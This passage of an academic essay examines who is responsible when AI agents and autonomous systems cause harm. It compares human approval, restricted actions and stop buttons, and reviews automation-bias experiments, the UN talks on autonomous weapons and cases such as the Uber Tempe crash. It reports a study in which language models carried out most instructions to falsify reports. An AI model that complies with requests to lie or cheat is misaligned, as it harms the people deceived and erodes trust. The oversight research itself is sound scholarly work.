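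Answerability requires less than culpability. Van de Poel and Sand think we may ask a person to account for something if we reasonably suspect that she had control over it. If a woman suddenly slaps the man she is talking to, he may ask her why, even if it turns out that a seizure moved her arm. Kiener would go further and say that people can owe an answer for harms they plainly could not control. On either view, a limit on autonomy can make someone answerable more easily than culpable.

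### Five kinds of limit

The table compares five limits that people might place on a machine.

| Limit | Control | Knowledge | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human approves each action | The supervisor can prevent any action | She learns what the machine is about to do, but not necessarily why or with what result | She must explain why she approved it |
| A narrow range of permitted actions | Those who set the range rule out everything else | They can study the permitted actions in advance | They must explain why they permitted the action |
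| No learning after release | The developer decides when the machine's behaviour changes, but nobody gains control over single actions | Test results stay valid for as long as conditions stay the same | The developer must explain the tests, and the deployer why it relied on them |
| Only reversible actions | Someone can undo an action before it does lasting harm | People can see the first results before they become final | Whoever should have undone the action must explain why they did not |
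| A human can stop the system | The supervisor can end what the machine is doing, but cannot direct it | She learns nothing new unless something warns her in time | She must explain why she did not stop it |

The main advantage of limiting a machine to a narrow range of actions is that people can examine those actions before anyone is in danger. The machine can still keep learning within that range. But an action that is usually safe can do harm on a particular occasion, and actions that are harmless individually can do damage together. For example, a purchasing agent limited to approved drugs could still buy so much of one that a neighbouring hospital runs out.

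Stopping a machine from learning after release addresses Matthias's worry most directly, because tests then stay valid for every copy. However, a fixed network is no easier to interpret than one that is still learning. Its developer may know that it gets one case in a thousand wrong, but not which one. Whether this excuses her depends on how precisely she must have foreseen the harm, which is disputed. The limit also makes machines less adaptable. Lifts that cannot learn, for example, will not adjust when a conference fills the 34th floor. A developer could reduce this drawback by collecting what the machines learn and testing each update before installing it, so that a human decides on every change.

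A rule that permits only reversible actions can still allow lasting harm if it applies to the wrong step. A hospital's AI purchasing agent might order only drugs that can be returned to the manufacturer, yet still contribute to a lasting injury once one of them is injected. The rule would work better if the pharmacy kept unfamiliar products locked away until someone had checked them. Checking them also has to be a particular person's job, because if nobody checks an order, it will stand even though it could have been reversed.

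The power to stop a machine gives a human less control than it seems to. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the term "trivial monitoring" for an arrangement in which a human can halt the machine but cannot otherwise affect the result. They accept that this can be crucial for safety. But someone who only watches may tire, trust the machine too much, or lack the nerve to interrupt it. Experiments on supervisors test how often this happens. Even an alert supervisor has no real control if the warning arrives too late. Stopping the machine can also do harm, as it would if the hospital switched off its purchasing agent during a shortage.

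### Does a human checker defeat the purpose?

Matthias's objection that an expert checker would make the machine pointless is fair if checking an answer takes as much work as finding it, but for many tasks it takes much less. Anyone can confirm that a key opens a lock, even if a locksmith took hours to make the key. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a person who only has to reject bad results doesn't need to be as good at the task as the machine, if she can recognise an error. Matthias's objection is strongest for tasks like reading an ambiguous scan, where recognising an error requires repeating the diagnosis.

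Sparrow accepts human approval as a temporary remedy but doubts that it will last. When he asked, the manager of Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme to build battlefield robots, was quick to insist that a human would approve any use of lethal force. But the military reasons for wanting autonomous weapons also favour letting them choose their targets and decide when to fire.

One reason is speed. Missiles are getting faster and more accurate, and Sparrow expects that air combat will often give pilots less time to react than a human needs to decide. Another is that the supervisor needs a radio link to the weapon. The enemy can jam or attack this link early in a war, which might disable a whole robot force. Once one country has weapons that can fight without supervision, all the others will have a strong incentive to copy it.

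This is a prediction about what armies will do, and it doesn't show that approval fails to make anyone responsible. The prediction also depends on competition. A hospital can take an extra hour to approve an order without giving an opponent an advantage, although it may face a milder version of the same pressure when it wants to save on staff.

Sparrow has a second objection, which applies even if armies keep the rule forever. Fighter pilots receive more information than they can interpret in time, so engineers were developing software that analyses the radar data and shows the pilot moving icons, each marked as friend or foe, with its threat level and probable course. The pilot decides whether to fire, but she relies on the software to identify the target. If an icon is wrong and she destroys a friendly aircraft, Sparrow asks whether we can still hold her responsible. Taking away the machine's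 power to fire therefore only shifts the question of who is responsible from the decision to fire to the identification of the target.

### A supervisor needs reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) think that a machine should often only recommend, leaving the decision to a human. They argue that this human can be responsible, meaning culpable for bad decisions and praiseworthy for good ones, only if she has access to an explanation of the recommendation.

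Their example is Herbert, a manager who chooses among job applicants with the help of a program that ranks them. An independent body has certified the program, so Herbert reasonably believes it is fair. But the program is biased against Black women, and it ranks an applicant called April last. Herbert follows the ranking and rejects her.

Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her. He did both in a single act, but he could have known only that he was rejecting her. Similarly, a person who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable wiring fault, electrocutes her neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the neighbour's death.

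An explanation would change this. If it showed that the program had counted April's race against her, Herbert would know that following the advice meant discriminating. More likely, it would list her university, hobbies and postcode as factors. Herbert might then notice that the university was historically Black and compare her with similar applicants. April would get a fair hearing if he rejected the advice, and she could rightly blame him if he followed it anyway.

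Baum and colleagues think the problem gets worse when Herbert disagrees with the program's advice. Suppose he has put April among the best three candidates because of her grades, experience and foreign language skills, but the program leaves her out. The program may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell which is true, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. The advice is therefore pointless when he agrees with it or already has conclusive reasons, and it undermines his responsibility when he disagrees and is unsure.

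This dilemma is slightly oversimplified. A human checker can be useful because she sometimes has conclusive reasons that the machine lacks. If Herbert knows that an applicant has forged her degree, he can overrule the program without learning how it works. An uncertain decision also need not be arbitrary. When Herbert and the program disagree, he could follow whichever has been right more often. Baum and colleagues allow for this but reply that the two may have equally good records, and that in hiring it is hard to tell who has been right, which seems true.

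Herbert's excuse may also be weaker than it looks. If he knows that such programs can have biases he cannot detect, he could refuse to use one that gives no reasons. People are sometimes to blame for approving what they cannot judge. This supports the practical conclusion of Baum and colleagues, since the sensible way to avoid such blame is to insist on an explanation.

The explanation must also be true. Baum and colleagues require it to contain information that contributed to the recommendation. Herbert would be more confident but no better informed if a program generated a persuasive explanation unrelated to how it ranked April.

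Baum and colleagues ask for a human decision-maker partly because the people behind a machine are often blameless. A company might use the fairest hiring program anyone could build, and the program might be fairer than any human manager but still wrong a few applicants. Nobody at the company has done anything wrong, yet Baum and colleagues want someone to be responsible for each of those decisions. They accept some gaps when time is extremely short or little is at stake. If self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers and an emergency leaves no time to hand over the controls, it may be right to let the cars drive alone. They do not extend this exception to lethal weapons because they consider the stakes too high.

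### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to require human control over the people and machines together, without requiring a person to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend a theory of meaningful human control that Santoni de Sio developed with the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. The theory has two conditions.

- **Tracking.** The whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts.
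- **Tracing.** For each relevant action, at least one person involved in the system's design, development or use must know enough about what it can and cannot do. She must also understand that others may hold her responsible for its behaviour, and be capable of living up to that role.

A machine can satisfy both conditions without a supervisor. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a self-driving car that keeps to its own lane, where it can easily read the signs and meets few surprises. They think many other autonomous systems would fail them. Present-day battlefields are too hard for machines to interpret, and a system that can reprogram itself may stop responding to its designers' and users' reasons. On this view, the important limits are therefore those on where a machine works and how it changes.

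A machine can also fail the conditions even if a human approves everything it does. If Herbert's company wants to treat applicants fairly but its program treats them unfairly, Herbert's approval doesn't make the arrangement respond to the company's reasons.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. An explanation may come too late or make sense only to a few specialists. And a well-trained commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be culpable for the civilians it kills, even if nobody can explain why it killed them. Baum and colleagues are less optimistic that anyone can be responsible for what a fully autonomous system does, because they look for a person responsible for the particular decision.

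Both may be right about different cases. If the weapon was too unpredictable for the mission, the commander is to blame because she took an unjustified risk. If the risk was acceptable and she had prepared properly, she seems blameless, however well she understood the weapon. Meaningful human control would therefore leave nobody to blame for some harms, although it would ensure that somebody could answer for them.

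The theory requires "sufficient" knowledge without specifying how much, and its tracing condition comes close to just requiring that someone be responsible. The theory is more useful as a checklist for designers than as a test of whether someone is to blame.

### Three hundred orders in a shift

In Version B of the hospital case, the pharmacist approves each of the agent's orders. She has control, because the replacement drug will not arrive if she rejects the order. Whether she has enough knowledge depends largely on how much time she gets.

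If the pharmacist has ninety orders to approve in an eight-hour shift, she can spend at most 320 seconds on each on average, even if she takes no breaks and does nothing else. If the hospital then lets the agent buy for more wards, until she has 300 orders to approve, the limit falls to 96 seconds.

Her screen shows the product, the price and the delivery date. To discover the problem, she must notice that this is not the usual product, find the leaflets for both, compare the preservatives and remember that some patients have poor kidney function. A pharmacist knows that two products with the same active ingredient can differ in other ways. If she had five minutes per order, she could probably have checked and would be at least partly to blame for the injury, but she has a much better excuse if she had 96 seconds.

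The hospital's managers may then be culpable for giving her a task that nobody could do properly. But they could also have been culpable in Version A, where the agent ordered alone, for deploying it without proper checks. If the pharmacist has an excuse, her approval has added another person who must answer to the patient but no one who deserves blame. It may even have made things worse, because Chiodo and colleagues warn that a human supervisor can become a scapegoat who shields the company behind a faulty system.

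The hospital could improve Version B without hiring anyone. Suppose 290 of the 300 orders repeat earlier ones and need only 30 seconds each. That leaves 20,100 seconds for the ten unfamiliar products, or about 33 minutes each. The agent could also list the reasons for its choice, as Baum and colleagues recommend. If the list included only the active ingredient, the price and the supplier's punctuality, a pharmacist would see that the preservative had played no part in the choice. She would then have the time and a reason to look at the leaflet, and she would be to blame if she did not.

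In Version C, the agent orders without approval, but only from a list of substitutes that the hospital's pharmacists drew up in advance. At an hour per product, a list of forty would take them one working week. An hour is more than 37 times as long as 96 seconds, and it gives them time to read leaflets and ask doctors which patients might react badly.

The replacement drug was on the list. If the pharmacists missed the warning in the leaflet, they are probably culpable, because they chose this product with enough time and training to choose well. If they noticed the warning and listed the drug only for patients with healthy kidneys, whoever failed to tell the ward is a better candidate for blame. But if the manufacturer changed the preservative after the pharmacists had finished the list, and nobody could reasonably have known, there may again be no one to blame.

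Version C therefore does more than a hurried Version B to restore a responsible human, even though the agent in Version C acts alone. This holds even as the agent keeps learning which suppliers are punctual, because the pharmacists have examined everything it can buy. The main drawback is that in a severe shortage every product on the list may be unavailable. The hospital could deal with this by combining the two versions, so that the agent orders listed products on its own and asks a pharmacist about anything else.

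### Proposals for AI agents

The best-known proposals to limit AI agents rest more on safety than on responsibility. In 2025 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people increase as users give an agent more control. If so, that is a reason to limit agents even if someone would be culpable for every harm they caused.

Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed a scale instead of a ban in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also from 2025. They name its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat the level as a choice developers can make regardless of the agent's capability, and suggest that certificates could record it. A hospital could learn from such a certificate how much its staff would have to do. It could not learn from the level alone whether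 the agent keeps learning, so two agents certified at the approver level could differ in the property that worried Matthias.

Chiodo and colleagues care about both safety and responsibility, and find that the two can conflict. They compare three ways to plan a car journey. The software may present one route for the driver to accept or reject, which they count as trivial monitoring. It may offer several routes and let her pick. Or she and the software may work out the route together, starting with when and where to travel. They prefer the last arrangement because each question the software asks reveals something about what it is doing, and the driver can correct it as they go. But if the journey goes wrong, it is harder to tell whose contribution was to blame than if she had only chosen from a list, where her part is obvious.

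They call this trade-off unavoidable. It is mostly a problem for culpability, since two people can both owe an answer for the same harm without anyone measuring their shares. It is also a reason to distrust an approval button, which makes it easy to name a human after an accident even though the person who pressed it may have understood very little.

The pharmacist in Version B is only a trivial monitor by Chiodo and colleagues' standard, because she can approve or reject an order but not change it. That seems too harsh if she has half an hour to study an unfamiliar drug, since how much a supervisor can contribute depends on her information and time as well as on how many options she has.

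### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems drafted the *Rolling text* (2025), which defines such a weapon as one that can select and attack targets unaided. The US Department of Defense uses a similar definition.

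The draft says that states should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, but it does not require a human to approve each attack. Like the chair's April 2026 summary, it also calls for a way to switch the weapon off in time and bars the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning during use. These measures correspond to three of the five limits: a narrow range of actions, no learning and the power to stop. A rule that permitted only reversible actions would be of little use here because killing is irreversible.

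The draft justifies these limits mainly by the need to comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war. A separate section on responsibility says that states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It also asks states to provide training, instructions and displays that operators can understand, to promote human responsibility and prevent unintended attacks.

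Saying that humans remain responsible does not make them morally responsible. If a commander could not have known what a weapon would do, Sparrow's objection to declaring her responsible still applies. The training and the understandable displays do more to make her responsible, because they help her meet the knowledge condition. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected for a related reason to one of the group's deletions from an earlier version, which had said that a weapon's effects should be predictable and explainable to those responsible for using it.

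The International Committee of the Red Cross reported that the July 2026 draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two stricter limits and defends both almost entirely on grounds of safety and law. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be a legitimate target then, but may be full of civilians by the time the weapon strikes. These arguments would be just as strong if a commander were culpable for every mistake.

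Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaigning organisations, told the group in March 2026 that meaningful responsibility is possible only if humans have meaningful control over weapons. According to ThePrint, the group's chair told Reuters that some states wanted new rules to close supposed "accountability gaps" in humanitarian law. Russia and the United States reply that existing law is enough.

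The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's review conference in November would open negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented this, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

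The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide whether the instrument will be binding only after it is drafted. The conference's Swiss president defended this as a significant step forward, but the Red Cross, quoted in the JURIST report, regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

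## What do experiments show about people who supervise machines?

If the hospital has a pharmacist approve its purchasing agent's orders, she might stop the agent's errors, feel responsible for the orders, or be blamed by others when an order does harm. The argument for limits requires something different, that she actually be responsible for the harm. Researchers can test whether supervisors stop errors by planting some and counting how many they catch. They can also ask supervisors how responsible they feel and ask onlookers whom they blame. But they cannot measure who is actually responsible, because that depends partly on how much control and knowledge responsibility requires, which measurement cannot settle.

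### Which errors supervisors catch

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) made the case for scepticism about human oversight before AI agents became common. Green examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and court rulings, that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress the human decision-maker's discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

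Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can satisfy the first by having somebody rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. People with real discretion often use it badly. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as the matches actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. Explanations of the machine, which policymakers hope will make oversight meaningful, can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines, but does not eliminate it.

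Green also reports a more encouraging case, in which child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a tool that predicts which children the authorities will remove from their homes. People also do better if they make a provisional decision before they see the machine's advice.

According to Green, judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That is plausible for forecasts, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, because nobody can look up the answer. It is less plausible for the purchasing agent's orders, which the pharmacist can check against a leaflet.

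In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check answers of this second kind. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors. The workers had to say whether each figure was correct, using rules that stayed on the screen.

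The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules to recognise. They also mistook a correct figure for an error. Recognising that it was correct took specialised knowledge, and only 21% of the workers did so.

The unsuitable preservative resembles the errors that most workers missed, because recognising it also takes understanding. If the pharmacist did no better than these workers, she would miss about seven in ten such errors. A trained pharmacist should do better than that, but she would probably still miss an unsuitable preservative more often than a misplaced decimal point.

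Beck and colleagues also required half the workers to correct any figure they rejected. These workers let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than those who liked it.

The workers spent an average of 55 seconds on the tables they judged correctly, and just as long on those they got wrong. After the researchers controlled for other differences between workers, the slower ones were somewhat more accurate. So giving the pharmacist five minutes per order instead of 96 seconds may help, but mainly if she knows what to look for.

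People paid to do small online tasks have little reason to care about emissions tables, and professionals may be more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks that suited their work. When researchers did find bias in such experts, it was much weaker than in other people.

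But professional experience does not always help. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) had human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the AI was designed to be fair. One reason may be that discrimination is hard to see in a single case, as it was for Herbert.

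These findings refine Green's general verdict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, explicitly mentions the bias. But supervisors who know about automation bias can still be subject to it.

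Most of this evidence concerns people who check one recommendation at a time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the usual models of oversight were designed for software that classifies a case and hands the result to a human. Someone who supervises an agent may have to judge a long series of actions that each look reasonable. Experiments on single recommendations cannot show how well people do this.

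### When supervisors feel responsible

A supervisor may fail to prevent a harm and still feel responsible for it. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Don't blame me*, with 274 online participants who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of the drone flying itself. Towards the end of each video, the drone had a problem, such as strong wind, a broken camera or a low battery, and a sound signalled the participant to take over. Ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

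The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One could choose any of the six actions. For the others, a simulated AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) describes the same experiment in more detail. In the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and it was always available. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. The participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

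Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those in any other group. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference.

The table gives the test statistic H, which is larger when the four groups differ more. If the groups did not really differ, H would exceed 7.8 about one time in twenty. H divided by 273, one less than the number of participants, is the share of the variation in people's ranks that their group accounts for.

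| What the researchers measured | H | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling responsible for the crash | 98.87 | 36% |
| Believing one had caused the crash or could have prevented it | 58.58 | 21% |
| Believing one could have foreseen the crash or understood it | 18.56 | 7% |
| Holding the AI system responsible | 11.35 | 4% |
| Correct decisions in the first nine rounds | 128.88 | 47% |

Participants with one action made the most correct decisions, as expected, because the AI had left them only the right one. They also decided faster. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy. Limiting participants to one action was the only restriction that clearly made the drone safer, but it also made them feel less responsible. The groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they held the AI's developer.

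People in the one-action group could reject the action but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Rejecting it could not save the drone, so Faas and colleagues suggest that people probably had only a "pseudo-choice". The pharmacist in Version B can also only approve or reject, but her choice is more meaningful because rejecting an unsuitable drug protects the patient, at least when the hospital can get another product in time.

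In the earlier paper, participants with only one action also found the task less meaningful, and the difference grew over the ten rounds. This may matter more in a job that lasts for years than in a forty-minute experiment. Among participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions, though they may have felt more autonomous because they were doing well.

The crash in the tenth round was unavoidable, so no participant met the control condition for it. Yet participants who had several actions to choose from felt more responsible than those who had one. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on how much control they appeared to have. Another possible explanation is that those with several actions were also thinking of drones they had crashed in earlier rounds, which participants with one action had hardly any chance to do.

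A company could make supervisors feel responsible without giving them any real control, just by offering them a second option as useless as the first. Faas and colleagues warn designers against this and argue that such oversight should not satisfy the law.

### When other people blame the supervisor

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and their colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a backup driver who could intervene, and each could be a human or a machine. When the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants mostly blamed the backup, whether it was a human or a machine.

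In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, so both made a mistake. When a human and a machine shared the car, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in each of the first two studies. They also blamed a machine main driver less when its backup was human (57 points) than when its backup was another machine (68 points), although it had done the same thing in both cases.

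Awad and Levine fear that juries will be too lenient with carmakers for this reason. But the gap in blame varied widely between their studies. It was about 11 points when they presented the crashes as newspaper articles, and less than 3 in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. People seem fairly consistent in blaming the human more, but the difference may be too small to decide many court cases.

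Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people blame the user more for a machine's mistake if they know that the machine had a manual mode. Blame may therefore shift to a user who did nothing, merely because he could have taken over, even if he had no good reason to do so.

Observers may blame people even when they think those people were less able to prevent the harm. TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* summarises an experiment by Niek Beckers and colleagues on cars that drive themselves but need a human to stay alert. Participants mainly blamed the driver for crashes, although they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid them.

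Yet people do give some weight to ability. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) had participants sort pictures of mushrooms into edible and poisonous with the help of an AI app. The participants then read a story in which the app's bad advice led to a poisoning. How much they blamed each party depended on whether they thought it had a duty to prevent the poisoning and was able to do so. Perhaps observers of car crashes give more weight to the duty. A driver who has agreed to watch the road has a clear duty to do so, even if few people can do it for hours.

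Green's second criticism of oversight policies is that they let agencies exploit this readiness to blame the nearest human. An agency can praise its algorithm when things go well and blame the staff who use it when things go badly. The researcher M. C. Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone". After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

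Green thinks the chief and the companies that supplied the system were more responsible than the detectives. Green proposes making agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and letting the public review and approve the plan. This would make it harder for senior officials to say they had relied on their staff, though it would not require anyone to supervise each decision better.

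### What people ask machines to do

A limit can also apply to how people instruct a machine. For example, a rule might require users to spell out what an agent may do instead of giving it only a goal. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the form of the instructions matters.

Their participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. They could therefore earn more by lying. In the first study, the researchers assigned 597 people to four ways of reporting:

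- **Reporting the rolls themselves.** About 95% were honest.
- **Writing rules for a machine.** For each of the six possible rolls, the participant told the machine which number to report. About 75% gave honest instructions.
- **Choosing training data.** The participant picked one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six. About 50% picked the honest one.
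- **Setting a goal.** The participant turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Only about 15% chose honesty.

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine, and the results for those who used it were nearly the same.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort at seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes rules has to tell the machine to report a six when the roll is a one, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can cheat without spelling out the lie. The number of honest people also fell when they wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, so delegation seems to weaken honesty even when people can't keep their instructions vague.

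This gives some support to limits that require explicit instructions. Such limits might deter people from asking for wrongdoing, and would leave a record of what they asked for. But vague instructions did not create a responsibility gap in this experiment. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine would do after learning from each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. People who chose the dishonest examples could therefore foresee the result, and were culpable for it. Explicit instructions would only make their culpability easier to prove.

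Explicit instructions do less to prevent accidents. A manager who had to write detailed rules for the purchasing agent might remember to mention preservatives, but only if she already knew they could be dangerous. And if she had to write a rule for every product, the agent would save her little work.

A rule can also discourage cheating without going that far. In another study, Köbis and colleagues let 390 people instruct a machine in their own words, as users of AI agents usually do today. About a quarter asked it to cheat, a share similar to that of people who wrote formal rules and far below that of people who turned the dial. Participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked other people.

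Language models followed instructions to cheat far more often than human assistants did. The human assistants carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by complying. Four language models carried out about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in a similar task about evading taxes. All four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now long outdated, so current ones may behave differently. Still, the comparison shows an easily overlooked benefit of human subordinates, which is that they can refuse. The most effective way to make the models refuse was to add an explicit ban on false reports to the end of the user's instructions. Such a ban is also a limit on autonomy, and it works without a supervisor.

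### Why measurements do not settle who is responsible

Suppose researchers repeated Version B of the hospital case with a hundred real pharmacists, and seventy of them approved the drug with the unsuitable preservative. We could not tell from that number alone whether the task was too hard and the seventy had an excuse, or whether most of them were careless. If seventy out of a hundred drivers read messages at the wheel, their number would not excuse any of them.

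Researchers could learn more by varying how much time the pharmacists have per order. If nearly all of them caught the problem in five minutes but almost none did in 96 seconds, lack of time would be a good excuse for missing it. Experiments on how well supervisors catch errors are therefore relevant to the control and knowledge conditions. But someone must still decide how much care we can reasonably expect of a pharmacist, and whether this particular one could have done better.

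Supervisors' feelings are weaker evidence of whether they are responsible. A driver may be reckless and feel no guilt, or blameless and feel terrible guilt, like Williams's lorry driver. The drone's supervisors felt responsible to different degrees for a crash that none of them could have prevented.

Observers' opinions might matter more to philosophers like Tigard, who treat responsibility as a practice. But if blame must also be fitting, it hardly seems right to blame a driver mainly because her car had a manual mode that she had no chance to use in time.

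These experiments may still affect who is responsible in future, because they change what deployers can be expected to know. A hospital manager who had never heard of automation bias might have believed in good faith that a pharmacist's approval would make the purchasing agent safe. A manager who knows that reviewers often miss errors of this kind, and still gives one pharmacist 300 orders to approve in a shift, has a much weaker excuse.

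## Who was held responsible when real systems caused harm?

Onlookers in experiments readily blame the human who supervises a machine. After a real accident, police, prosecutors, juries and governments assign the blame, and their decisions can send people to prison and cost companies a great deal of money. A few well-documented cases show whom they held responsible, though not whether those people and companies deserved it.

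### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term for situations in which a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted on 28 March 1979. A valve had jammed open, and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". It later emerged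 that the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

In 2009 an Air France airliner flying from Rio de Janeiro to France crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The nose rose so far that the computer discarded the sensor readings and stopped warning of a stall. Whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, the warning sounded again. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that mainly needed monitoring. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

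Elish thinks the way regulators certify autopilots contributes to this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot has malfunctioned under the official rules.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and people blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. Months of inquiries had traced the accidents to the manufacturer before they became public.

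Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she chose examples that illustrate her idea. The operators in them also made real mistakes. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators switched off emergency pumps that were running. "Crumple zone" can therefore describe two different injustices. A person may get blame she doesn't deserve, because nobody in her position could have done better, or she may deserve some blame but be the only one who gets any. The hospital's pharmacist, with 96 seconds for each order, could easily suffer the first. The safety driver in the best-known self-driving car case is closer to the second.

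### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it ignored her previous positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers also had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

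The software detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It did not brake for the first second, because Uber's engineers had built in a delay to avoid hard braking at false alarms and to let the driver take over. It still did not brake hard after that, because the engineers had ruled out emergency braking that could only soften a crash, not prevent it.

Vasquez was looking down. The investigators found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip and had looked towards the phone for about a third of that time. They calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. They named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

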